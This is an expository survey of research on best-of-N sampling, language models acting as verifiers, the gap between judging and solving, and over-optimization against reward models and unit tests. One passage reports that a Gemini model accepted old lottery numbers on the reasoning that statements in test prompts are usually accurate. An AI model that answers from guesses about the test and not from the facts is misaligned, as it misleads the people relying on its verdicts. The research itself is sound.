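Best-of-N submits a correct answer only if the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) work out the consequences in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*.

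Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy if a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many candidates, the result depends on whether correct or wrong candidates produce the more extreme high scores. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, dip and then recover, or rise and then fall. The last pattern, called over-optimization, would explain the drop that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond about 400 candidates.

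The condition is simple when scores are normally distributed. Let correct candidates have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Accuracy rises and then falls, eventually to zero, when $\mu_c > \mu_w$ but $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, that is, when correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. The error curve leads to the same conclusion, because almost every candidate with a high enough score is wrong, which makes the curve's slope at the origin zero.

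The highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The wrong candidates' maximum catches up with the correct candidates' maximum when

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n},$$

and solving for $n$ gives

$$n^* = e^{k^2/2},$$

where $k = (\mu_c-\mu_w)/(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)$ is the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations.

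Suppose correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, then $k$ is 2, the exponent is 2 and $n^*$ is about 7. If it is 1.25, then $k$ is 4, the exponent is 8 and $n^*$ is about 3,000. A small change in the spread of the wrong answers' scores therefore changes the crossover by a factor of about 400.

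Yano and colleagues describe $n^*$ as a scale rather than the exact best $N$, and the two can differ greatly. The formula ignores $p$, uses a rough approximation for the maximum, and marks where the two maxima are equal, which isn't where accuracy peaks. For a generator that is right half the time, accuracy calculated directly from the two bell curves peaks near 5 candidates in the first example. In the second, it peaks at about 74% near 30 candidates and falls to about 63% by 3,000. In Yano and colleagues' simulations, $n^*$ agreed well with the best $N$, but evidently it doesn't for every choice of means and spreads.

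Even when correct answers are more likely to receive the highest verifier scores, the success rate grows more slowly than coverage. If scores are normally distributed with a larger spread for correct answers, the failure rate shrinks roughly as a power of $n$, while the chance that none of the $n$ candidates is correct shrinks exponentially.

Yano and colleagues use the crossover to decide when to stop drawing candidates early. A user doesn't know which candidates are correct, so their method fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores seen so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other curve is wider, the method estimates $n^*$ and stops after drawing that many candidates. It always draws at least 32, because the approximation is poor for smaller numbers.

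They used several leading reward models to score the candidates that Brown and colleagues had released, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had higher mean scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a combination that leads to over-optimization. With the reward model for which over-optimization was most common, the stopping rule beat ordinary best-of-N on the affected problems and used fewer candidates. It did not improve accuracy on problems where more candidates kept helping.

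The rule labels the curves the wrong way round if wrong answers score higher on average. It can also stop far too late when the two spreads are close, because it relies on $n^*$. In the second example above, it would continue to about 3,000 candidates, long after the peak.

### How good best-of-N can be

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close best-of-N comes to the best that any method could do with the same generator and reward model. They allow answers to vary in quality instead of being simply right or wrong. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-N falls short of an ideal system by at most

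$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the generator's answers. $C$ measures how much more often, on average, the ideal system returns its answers than the generator writes them. The paper calls $C$ a coverage coefficient, but it differs from the coverage defined earlier. For a problem with only right and wrong answers, $C$ is $1/p$. $C/N$ shrinks as the system draws more candidates and becomes more likely to have a good one. The other term grows because a larger sample contains more of the rare answers that the reward model badly overrates.

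Even when a reward model's average error is tiny, best-of-N can often select a bad answer if there are many candidates. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest score of all. The reward model's mean squared error could be as low as 0.0001. Best-of-N would return a worthless answer 0.1% of the time with ten candidates and 63% of the time with 10,000.

The best $N$ balances the two terms, but even then the shortfall is generally of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the smallest achievable shortfall is of order $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

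Best-of-N reaches the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, under a stricter condition. The ideal system must raise the probability of any single answer by at most a modest factor, $C_\infty$, and the user must choose $N$ close to $C_\infty\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. On problems with only right and wrong answers, the ideal system raises every correct answer's probability by the same factor, $1/p$, so $C_\infty$ equals the average and a well-chosen $N$ is close to optimal. Huang and colleagues expect Best-of-N to be at a bigger disadvantage where graders assess a proof's soundness as well as its final answer.

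Even an optimal method can have a weak guarantee. For a right-or-wrong problem, the best guarantee is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/p}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 0.22 at $p=0.2$, but at $p=0.01$ it is 1, which guarantees nothing.

In best-of-N, the single number $N$ controls both how widely the system searches and how far it trusts extreme scores. Huang and colleagues' alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates these. It works as follows:

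1. Draw $N$ candidates and score them.
2. Find a cutoff such that the scores exceed it by $\beta$ on average, counting scores below it as zero. The user chooses $\beta$.
3. Go through the candidates and accept each with a probability equal to its distance above the cutoff, divided by the distance from the cutoff to the maximum possible score. Submit the first one accepted.

A high score makes a candidate more likely to be selected but doesn't guarantee it. If scores range from 0 to 1 and average more than 0.1, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 limits any answer's probability of being selected to about ten times its probability under the generator. The worthless answer in the example would then be selected at most about once in a thousand tries, whether $N$ is a hundred or a million.

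For any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee has no term that grows with $N$. With the right $\beta$, it matches the best achievable rate, but the right value depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which users rarely know. In practice, they would have to tune $\beta$ on problems with known answers.

The experiments support the claim about safety more than a claim of higher accuracy. With the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N with 8,192 candidates lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers. The pessimistic rule, with the best $\beta$, raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the pessimistic rule 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks weren't statistically significant. This fits the theory, since answers in all of these tasks were either right or wrong.

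### What breaks the assumptions

All of these results assume that the candidates for a problem are independent draws from one generator. This assumption holds when a system samples the same model repeatedly, but fails when an agent reads its earlier attempts before making the next one, since one misunderstanding can then make every attempt wrong. Iyengar also warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers could bias the success formula, especially at large $N$.

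The formula lets $t$ and $f$ differ between problems, but people are likely to plug in averages, which can be misleading. In Iyengar's data, the public tests for most CodeContests problems accepted no wrong programs, while those for a few problems accepted many. Most problems therefore have no ceiling below 100%, but those few may have a very low one. A language model that judged software fixes was also more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones.

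Nor do several verifiers necessarily make independent mistakes. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH500 problems, a third fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Multiplying the judges' individual false-positive rates would make such agreement look far rarer than it is. (Whether repeated checks help or hurt depends on a condition that matters when dividing a fixed budget.)

The assumption most likely to fail unnoticed is that the verifier's error rates stay the same when the generator changes. With HumanEval's original tests as the verifier, Iyengar found that the false-positive rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, to 31% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are subtler, so a larger share of them pass the tests.

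This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false positives on the same benchmark. They measured the share of *passing* programs that were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of *wrong* programs that passed. A strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, so its higher $p$ can more than make up for its higher $f$, though by less than someone would predict from the weak model's error rates.

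Recalibration can remove the effect for verifiers that give scores, but it isn't possible for test suites, which have no threshold to reset. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often.

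## Tests of whether language models judge better than they solve

Researchers have tested dozens of language models to see whether they judge answers better than they produce them. The results depend heavily on how the researchers compare the two abilities.

### Correcting for chance

A coin toss labels half of all answers correctly as right or wrong, while a random guess at an open-ended mathematics problem is almost never right. So a model that solves 40% of such problems and correctly labels 70% of other models' answers doesn't necessarily judge better than it solves.

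A judge's accuracy also depends on the mix of candidates. If 90% of them are correct, a judge that accepts everything labels 90% correctly. Balanced accuracy removes this effect by averaging the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects. The judge that accepts everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

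A verifier can reach a balanced accuracy of 70% without any skill at checking. It could ignore the candidate's reasoning, solve the problem again, and accept the candidate only if the two answers match. If it solves 40% of the problems, it accepts 40% of the correct candidates. If its mistakes never coincide with the candidate's, it also rejects every wrong one, so its balanced accuracy is 70%. For a verifier that solves a share $q$ of the problems, the balanced accuracy is $(1+q)/2$. This formula slightly overstates what solving the problem again achieves, since models sometimes make the same mistake.

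Other studies measure how much the judgements improve the submitted answers. They compare the accuracy of the accepted candidates with that of all the candidates. In the notation of the success formula, this gain from filtering is

$$\frac{a}{s}-p=\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{s}.$$

The gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts correct candidates more often than wrong ones, that is, when its balanced accuracy is above 50%. The size of the gain also depends on the generator's accuracy. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones adds 25 percentage points if the generator is right half the time, but only 3 points if the generator is right 95% of the time.

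*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as this gain. It also reports a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. The relative gaps in the two examples are 50% and 66%. A positive gap shows that a model's judgements contain information that the model doesn't use in a single attempt, but the model may still be right no more often as a judge than as a solver.

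### Fifteen models judging one another

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both generators and verifiers. Their 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 university-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Each model answered every problem 64 times. The models then acted as generative verifiers, judging eight of each generator's 64 answers to each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it.

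Verifiers accepted more correct answers as problems got easier, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. This is partly because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so their own mistakes can lead them to reject a correct one. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers contained a solving mistake of this kind.

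Wrong answers from stronger generators were harder to catch. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics answers, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the newer Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to strong models failing on harder problems.

The weaker models' mistakes were often visible in their written solutions. One answer by Llama-3.1-8B stated that 2 plus an odd prime gives an odd sum, then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum of two primes from its list is always even. Stronger models' wrong solutions contained fewer contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing answers. They might overlook a case early on but be consistent after that. Iyengar found the same effect with test suites, which passed a larger share of a strong model's wrong programs than of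 a weaker model's.

A verifier's own solving ability predicted its balanced accuracy well overall, but less well on very hard or very easy problems:

- On medium problems, which the average model solved 40–50% of the time, the relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, even for the better solvers.
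- On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the weaker judge missed subtle errors in strong models' solutions.

On hard reasoning problems with few answer options, verifiers did worse than a coin toss. If there are three options and the verifier's own answer is always wrong, it rejects every correct candidate and accepts the half of the wrong candidates that match its answer. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%.

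On mathematics problems that the average model solved 20–30% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%, and each had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Solving the problems again and comparing answers would give a balanced accuracy of at most 70% and 80%, respectively. On medium problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with a solve-and-compare benchmark of 90%. These models were therefore not clearly better at judging than at solving, although their balanced accuracy was often higher than their success rate.

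In a small comparison on fairly easy problems, GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens to check an answer and 482 to solve a problem. Using GPT-4o to filter answers from Qwen3-4B, a small model, raised their accuracy from 93.8% to 95.4%, about the same as GPT-4o's own accuracy of 95.2%.

Filtering helped most with weak to middling generators, whose mistakes the verifier could catch. The clearest case involves two open Google models, Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. The larger model led by 10.3 points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead fell to 2.5 points, a 75.7% reduction. Across the full problem sets, filtering mostly closed 30–50% of the gap between weaker and stronger generators.

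A better verifier didn't always help. GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier shrank on the easiest and hardest problems, and when the generator was strong. In those cases, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about ten percentage points.

### Recognising and recalling facts

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for at least three different things. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone can't remember a name but can pick it out of a list. A computational gap exists when a solution takes fewer steps to check than to find, as with Hamiltonian cycles. An aesthetic gap exists when someone can recognise excellent work, such as great prose, but can't produce it.

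The researchers chose to study facts because a fact has an objectively correct answer and can be traced to particular training examples. But nobody can say how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so they invented 150 facts. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure, and separately asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They also asked whether it cured real diseases such as malaria, to make sure the models hadn't just learned to say yes whenever a question mentioned Hoibalbali.

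All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. At some points recognition was well above chance while recall was near zero, a gap that no correction for chance would remove. The gap usually closed with more training, but it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. The training loss, the error measure that developers normally watch, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

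The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher value. Larger models and models that had trained longer on the invented facts kept more of their recognition ability.

Persistent recognition can also lead models to accept outdated answers. In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in every paraphrase and continued training. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to verify them, which the paper calls a "multi-verse" state. The new training sentences didn't include any statement that the old answer was wrong, and real news often omits this too.

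Davidson and colleagues couldn't control how commercial models were trained, so they tested these models on real facts that had received different amounts of coverage: daily closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of professional basketball games, and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made wrong versions by shifting a closing value by up to 2%, changing a score by up to ten points, or altering two of the lottery numbers. Models could neither recall nor recognise the least-covered facts. They could recognise but not recall facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with still more.

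The averages over all three kinds of fact need correcting for chance. If a model has learned a share $k$ of the facts and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right, its recognition accuracy is $k+(1-k)/2$. Doubling that accuracy and subtracting 1 gives $k$, which can be compared directly with recall. The paper defines a correction for chance but doesn't apply one to these averages, so the last column of the table gives the corrected values.

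| Model | Recall | Recognition (balanced accuracy) | Recognition corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | below zero |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% |

The correction removes nearly all of the average gap. It also weakens the paper's conclusion that smaller models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, have wider gaps. Without the correction, the gap widens as a model gets worse, because recall can fall to zero while guessing keeps recognition near 50%.

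For some facts, a gap remains after the correction. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Its corrected recognition is 68%, 18 points above its recall. Partial memory could explain this, since a model that remembers roughly how a game went can reject some wrong scores without knowing the right one. But the corrected gap is close to zero on average, so it must be negative for some other facts.

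The commercial models also had trouble rejecting answers that were correct for a different date. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song had held a certain place in the US singles chart in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

### Cases with no gap or a reversed one

Two years earlier, Song and colleagues had found no gap between judging and solving on factual questions. They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, which had not been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, Qwen2-72B was right 41% of the time, and filtering its answers by its own judgments changed that by less than one percentage point. Their explanation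 is that a model either knows the answer to a trivia question or doesn't, so checking adds almost nothing.

Davidson and colleagues reply that the gap exists only for facts that a model has seen a moderate number of times, and that the models in the earlier study had probably seen these facts often enough for recall to catch up. This explanation is hard to reconcile with 41% accuracy, unless the model had learned nearly every fact either thoroughly or not at all. A difference in method may matter more. The models in *The Future of Facts* judged answers that somebody else supplied, while those in *Mind the Gap* judged their own. A model is likely to accept its own wrong answer because it already found that answer plausible.

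*Mind the Gap* also reports results on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers raised this to about 26%. The smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing, even though checking an answer only requires confirming that no number repeats in a row, column or block. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of checking mathematics but few of checking sudoku.

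West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models might be better at producing work than at understanding it, whereas a person who can write or draw something impressive usually understands it. Their experiments with text and images supported this, though the results varied by task. Understanding a piece of work is a broader ability than judging whether an answer is correct, so these results don't directly contradict those on mathematics or facts.

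Software testing provides a closer counterexample. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which models were better at writing test oracles, which specify a program's correct result, than at classifying oracles as correct or incorrect. In the paper's own experiments, models followed the more usual pattern and judged single solutions better than they wrote out complete sets of acceptable ones. Writing a test oracle, which can be a single statement, is a very different task from listing every acceptable solution. Models are more likely to judge better than they write when the writing task is long and exacting.

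Another early negative result concerns self-correction, in which a model reviews and rewrites its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to do this without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse.

Self-correction can lower accuracy even if the model judges better than chance. Suppose a model is right on 80 problems out of 100, and on review it rejects 10% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If it replaces the 8 correct answers with wrong ones and fixes all 4 wrong ones, it ends up with 76 right. If a system used the same judgements only to filter candidates, accuracy would rise from 80% to about 82%, because a filter can discard a correct candidate and submit another correct one in its place.

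### What later reasoning models do

Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write long working before they answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models, including two families of reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on nine benchmarks. The study measured the gain from filtering when a model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

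The reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. They were more useful for judging answers from related models, and most useful for judging answers from other model families. Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained more from judging their own answers.

Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This evidence is indirect, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything. If they are right, reasoning models have partly overcome the self-correction problem of 2023, and a separate check adds little because the first answer already includes one.

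The paper's other explanation is that models are biased towards solutions that resemble their own. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. But a stronger model that judges itself is also checking a stronger generator's answers, and *Variation in Verification* found that any verifier has trouble with a strong generator's mistakes. A stronger solver also leaves less room for improvement. The tests don't fully separate these effects from the bias. They also excluded answers that reached the length limit of 8,192 tokens without a final result, which may have removed some of the reasoning models' hardest cases.

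A strong generator's mistakes are still hard to catch when the verifier is a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues repeated their tests with two Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode as verifiers. These models also rejected fewer wrong answers when the generator was stronger, but unlike the ordinary models, they rejected more wrong answers as problems got easier.

When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning setting from low to medium, factual recall hardly changed in any of the six commercial models. At the medium setting, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of correct statements, up from 71%, but it also accepted 57% of wrong ones, up from 46%. Its balanced accuracy rose by only four points, so most of the change was a greater tendency to accept statements whether or not they were correct.

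Some answers relied on guesses about the test. For example, a Gemini model accepted the numbers given for an old lottery draw because it reasoned that statements in prompts like this are usually accurate. GPT 5.4 nano often declined to state the lottery numbers but never declined to verify them, although its verdicts were no more accurate than random guessing.

### Conditions for a gap

The gain from filtering depends on the type of task, roughly as complexity theory suggests. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on sudoku, on logic puzzles that ask for values satisfying a list of conditions, and on school and competition mathematics. Gains were smaller on commonsense and specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, and on matrix multiplication, where models had no quick check to use.

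The verifier also needs some minimum ability. Song and colleagues found that models as small as 0.5 billion parameters solved some of the school math problems in GSM8K but gained nothing from judging their own answers. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with training compute.

Gains from verification are largest when the generator is right often enough to supply good candidates but still makes mistakes that the verifier can detect. A verifier from a different model family is more likely to detect them. For factual knowledge, the best evidence that models judge better than they solve comes from facts that a model has encountered a few times but not yet learned to recall.

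Training can also shrink the gap. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on their own filtered answers to GSM8K. Accuracy rose, but the gap fell close to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of the model's size. Coverage over many attempts also fell, perhaps because the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers and so filtered them out. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and used the last answer to guide the training of all three. Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the gap shrank by 26–40%. A gap measured on one version of a model may therefore be much smaller in the next if its developers have trained it on its own judgements.

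## Experiments on over-optimizing against a verifier

Even a model that is better at judging solutions than at producing them makes some mistakes in judging, and these mistakes matter more as a system chooses among more candidates. Measuring this effect directly is expensive because someone has to establish the true quality of thousands of candidates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by treating a large reward model's scores as the true quality.

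### Gold and proxy reward models

The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, originally trained on human preferences, to label which response was better in each of 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday instructions. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. A generator then wrote many responses to each prompt, and best-of-N picked the one with the highest proxy score. Because the gold model could easily score every response, the researchers could measure the "true" score at any N.

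As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curve, the researchers needed a measure of how far selection had moved the answers from what the generator would normally write. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new system is than the old one to give the answers it gives. For best-of-N this is

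$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The formula follows from ranking all possible answers by proxy score. A random answer's percentile $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the percentile of the best of N has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, which equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$ because $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/N$. It is 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for a thousand, and each further tenfold increase adds about 2.3.

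With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each proxy. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the gain would be 0.83 with ten candidates, reach its peak of 1 near 150, and slip back to 0.81 by 10,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million candidates. Over-optimization in best-of-N can therefore be slow, and most of the benefit comes from the first few candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still held.

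Both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the researchers could predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. Larger proxies gave better gold scores overall. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but four times as much new data improved it substantially.

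Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores two points above average on the proxy will then be one point above average in truth. Selection delivers half of what the proxy promises, but a higher proxy score still means a better response on average. For the gold score to fall, the errors have to be of another kind, for example when the proxy rewards some feature that the gold model doesn't value, or when the noise has occasional extreme values. (The crossover formula for best-of-N describes one such case, in which wrong answers' scores vary more than correct ones'.)

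The gold model was built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, which may make it easier for them to imitate than people are. Its labels were also perfectly consistent, while human annotators often disagree. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were noisy, roughly the level of disagreement in real annotation. In that experiment, best-of-N started to get worse beyond 16 candidates.

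### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the proxy learned from $M$ comparisons and selection may move the answers by a divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

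$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}.$$

The first limit arises because the comparisons cover few responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and if quality is normally distributed, the best of $2M$ responses is only about $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. More searching can't get a larger improvement from the data. The second limit applies even with a perfect verifier, because a small divergence allows little selection.

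The practical advice is to let $K$ grow with $\log M$. Since $K$ is about $\log N - 1$ for best-of-N, the useful number of candidates grows as some power of the number of comparisons. The theorem explains why gains run out, but not why they reverse. In the paper's construction, the proxy is as good as its data allows, so excess selection wastes effort but does no harm. Real proxies overrate some responses, and the gold score falls when selection picks them.

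Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This N closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99.2% of the variation with the smallest proxy, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for roughly logarithmic returns than for the square root. When the researchers randomly reversed a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95–96%.

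Because the gain grows so slowly with the number of comparisons $M$, extra labelling is an expensive way to allow more selection. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%.

### Unit tests as the verifier

Unit tests fail differently from reward models because a program either passes or doesn't. Drawing more candidates therefore doesn't select for ever more extreme scores, and accuracy on each problem levels off at the precision ceiling, the share of passing programs that are correct.

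Stroebl and colleagues measured that ceiling on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of short programming tasks. They again used the original tests as the verifier and extended tests to judge whether programs were correct. Models that were less accurate on their first attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests, and this relationship was nearly linear across several model families.

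Many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The problem might be fixable by improving those tests first, but a benchmark with better tests would also show a smaller gap.

In the experiment with penalties for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and with a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning users would do better not to ask the model. The risk of submitting a wrong program rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B, but it rose gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and many more attempts could be worthwhile for them when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

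They also looked at ten wrong programs that had passed the original tests. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. The tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Others failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list, or were too slow for large ones. Some tasks don't specify what to do with unusual inputs, so a few of the "wrong" programs may be reasonable readings of an unclear instruction.

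Incorrect programs that passed the tests also followed style guidelines less often than correct programs did. The researchers had asked for particular naming conventions, comments, and limits on the length of lines and functions, and the difference held for every model and every measure. A user who relies on weak tests is thus likely to get code that is both wrong and harder to read, which makes the fault harder to find later.

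The problem also affects newer and harder benchmarks than HumanEval. According to a 2026 audit by Rajan, 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software issues, accept an incorrect fix.

### Why a strong model's mistakes pass more often

Iyengar's false-positive rates for HumanEval are 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's wrong programs pass the tests more often. A larger share of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs can still be wrong if it writes far fewer correct ones. This would happen if, for example, Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, and the tests accepted every correct program.

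| Out of 100 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong but accepted | 1.35 | 3.1 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The tests' error rate does not carry over from one model to the other. One in 30 of the strong model's accepted programs is wrong, but someone who applied the 1.5% error rate measured on the weak model would expect about one in 600.

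When tests were the verifier, wrong programs from more capable models tended to pass more often. The rank correlation between a model's ability and the share of its wrong programs that passed was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

Reward models show a similar effect at a fixed threshold because they give higher scores to the stronger model's answers, whether right or wrong. If every score rises by half a point, a threshold that accepted 90% of correct answers now accepts more of them, and more wrong answers too. Raising the threshold by half a point restores both rates, which is why Iyengar could remove the effect by resetting the threshold for each generator.

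A test suite has no such setting. Even if a builder scores programs by the number of tests they pass, a wrong program that passes all of them gets the same score as a correct one, so no threshold can exclude it without also excluding every correct program. The only remedy is to write more tests, which means building a new verifier.

Recalibration requires correct answers from the new generator, so somebody has to label a sample each time the generator changes. Iyengar compared only two generators, both from the Llama 3.1 family, on one mathematics benchmark, but Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with Iyengar's. When they replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

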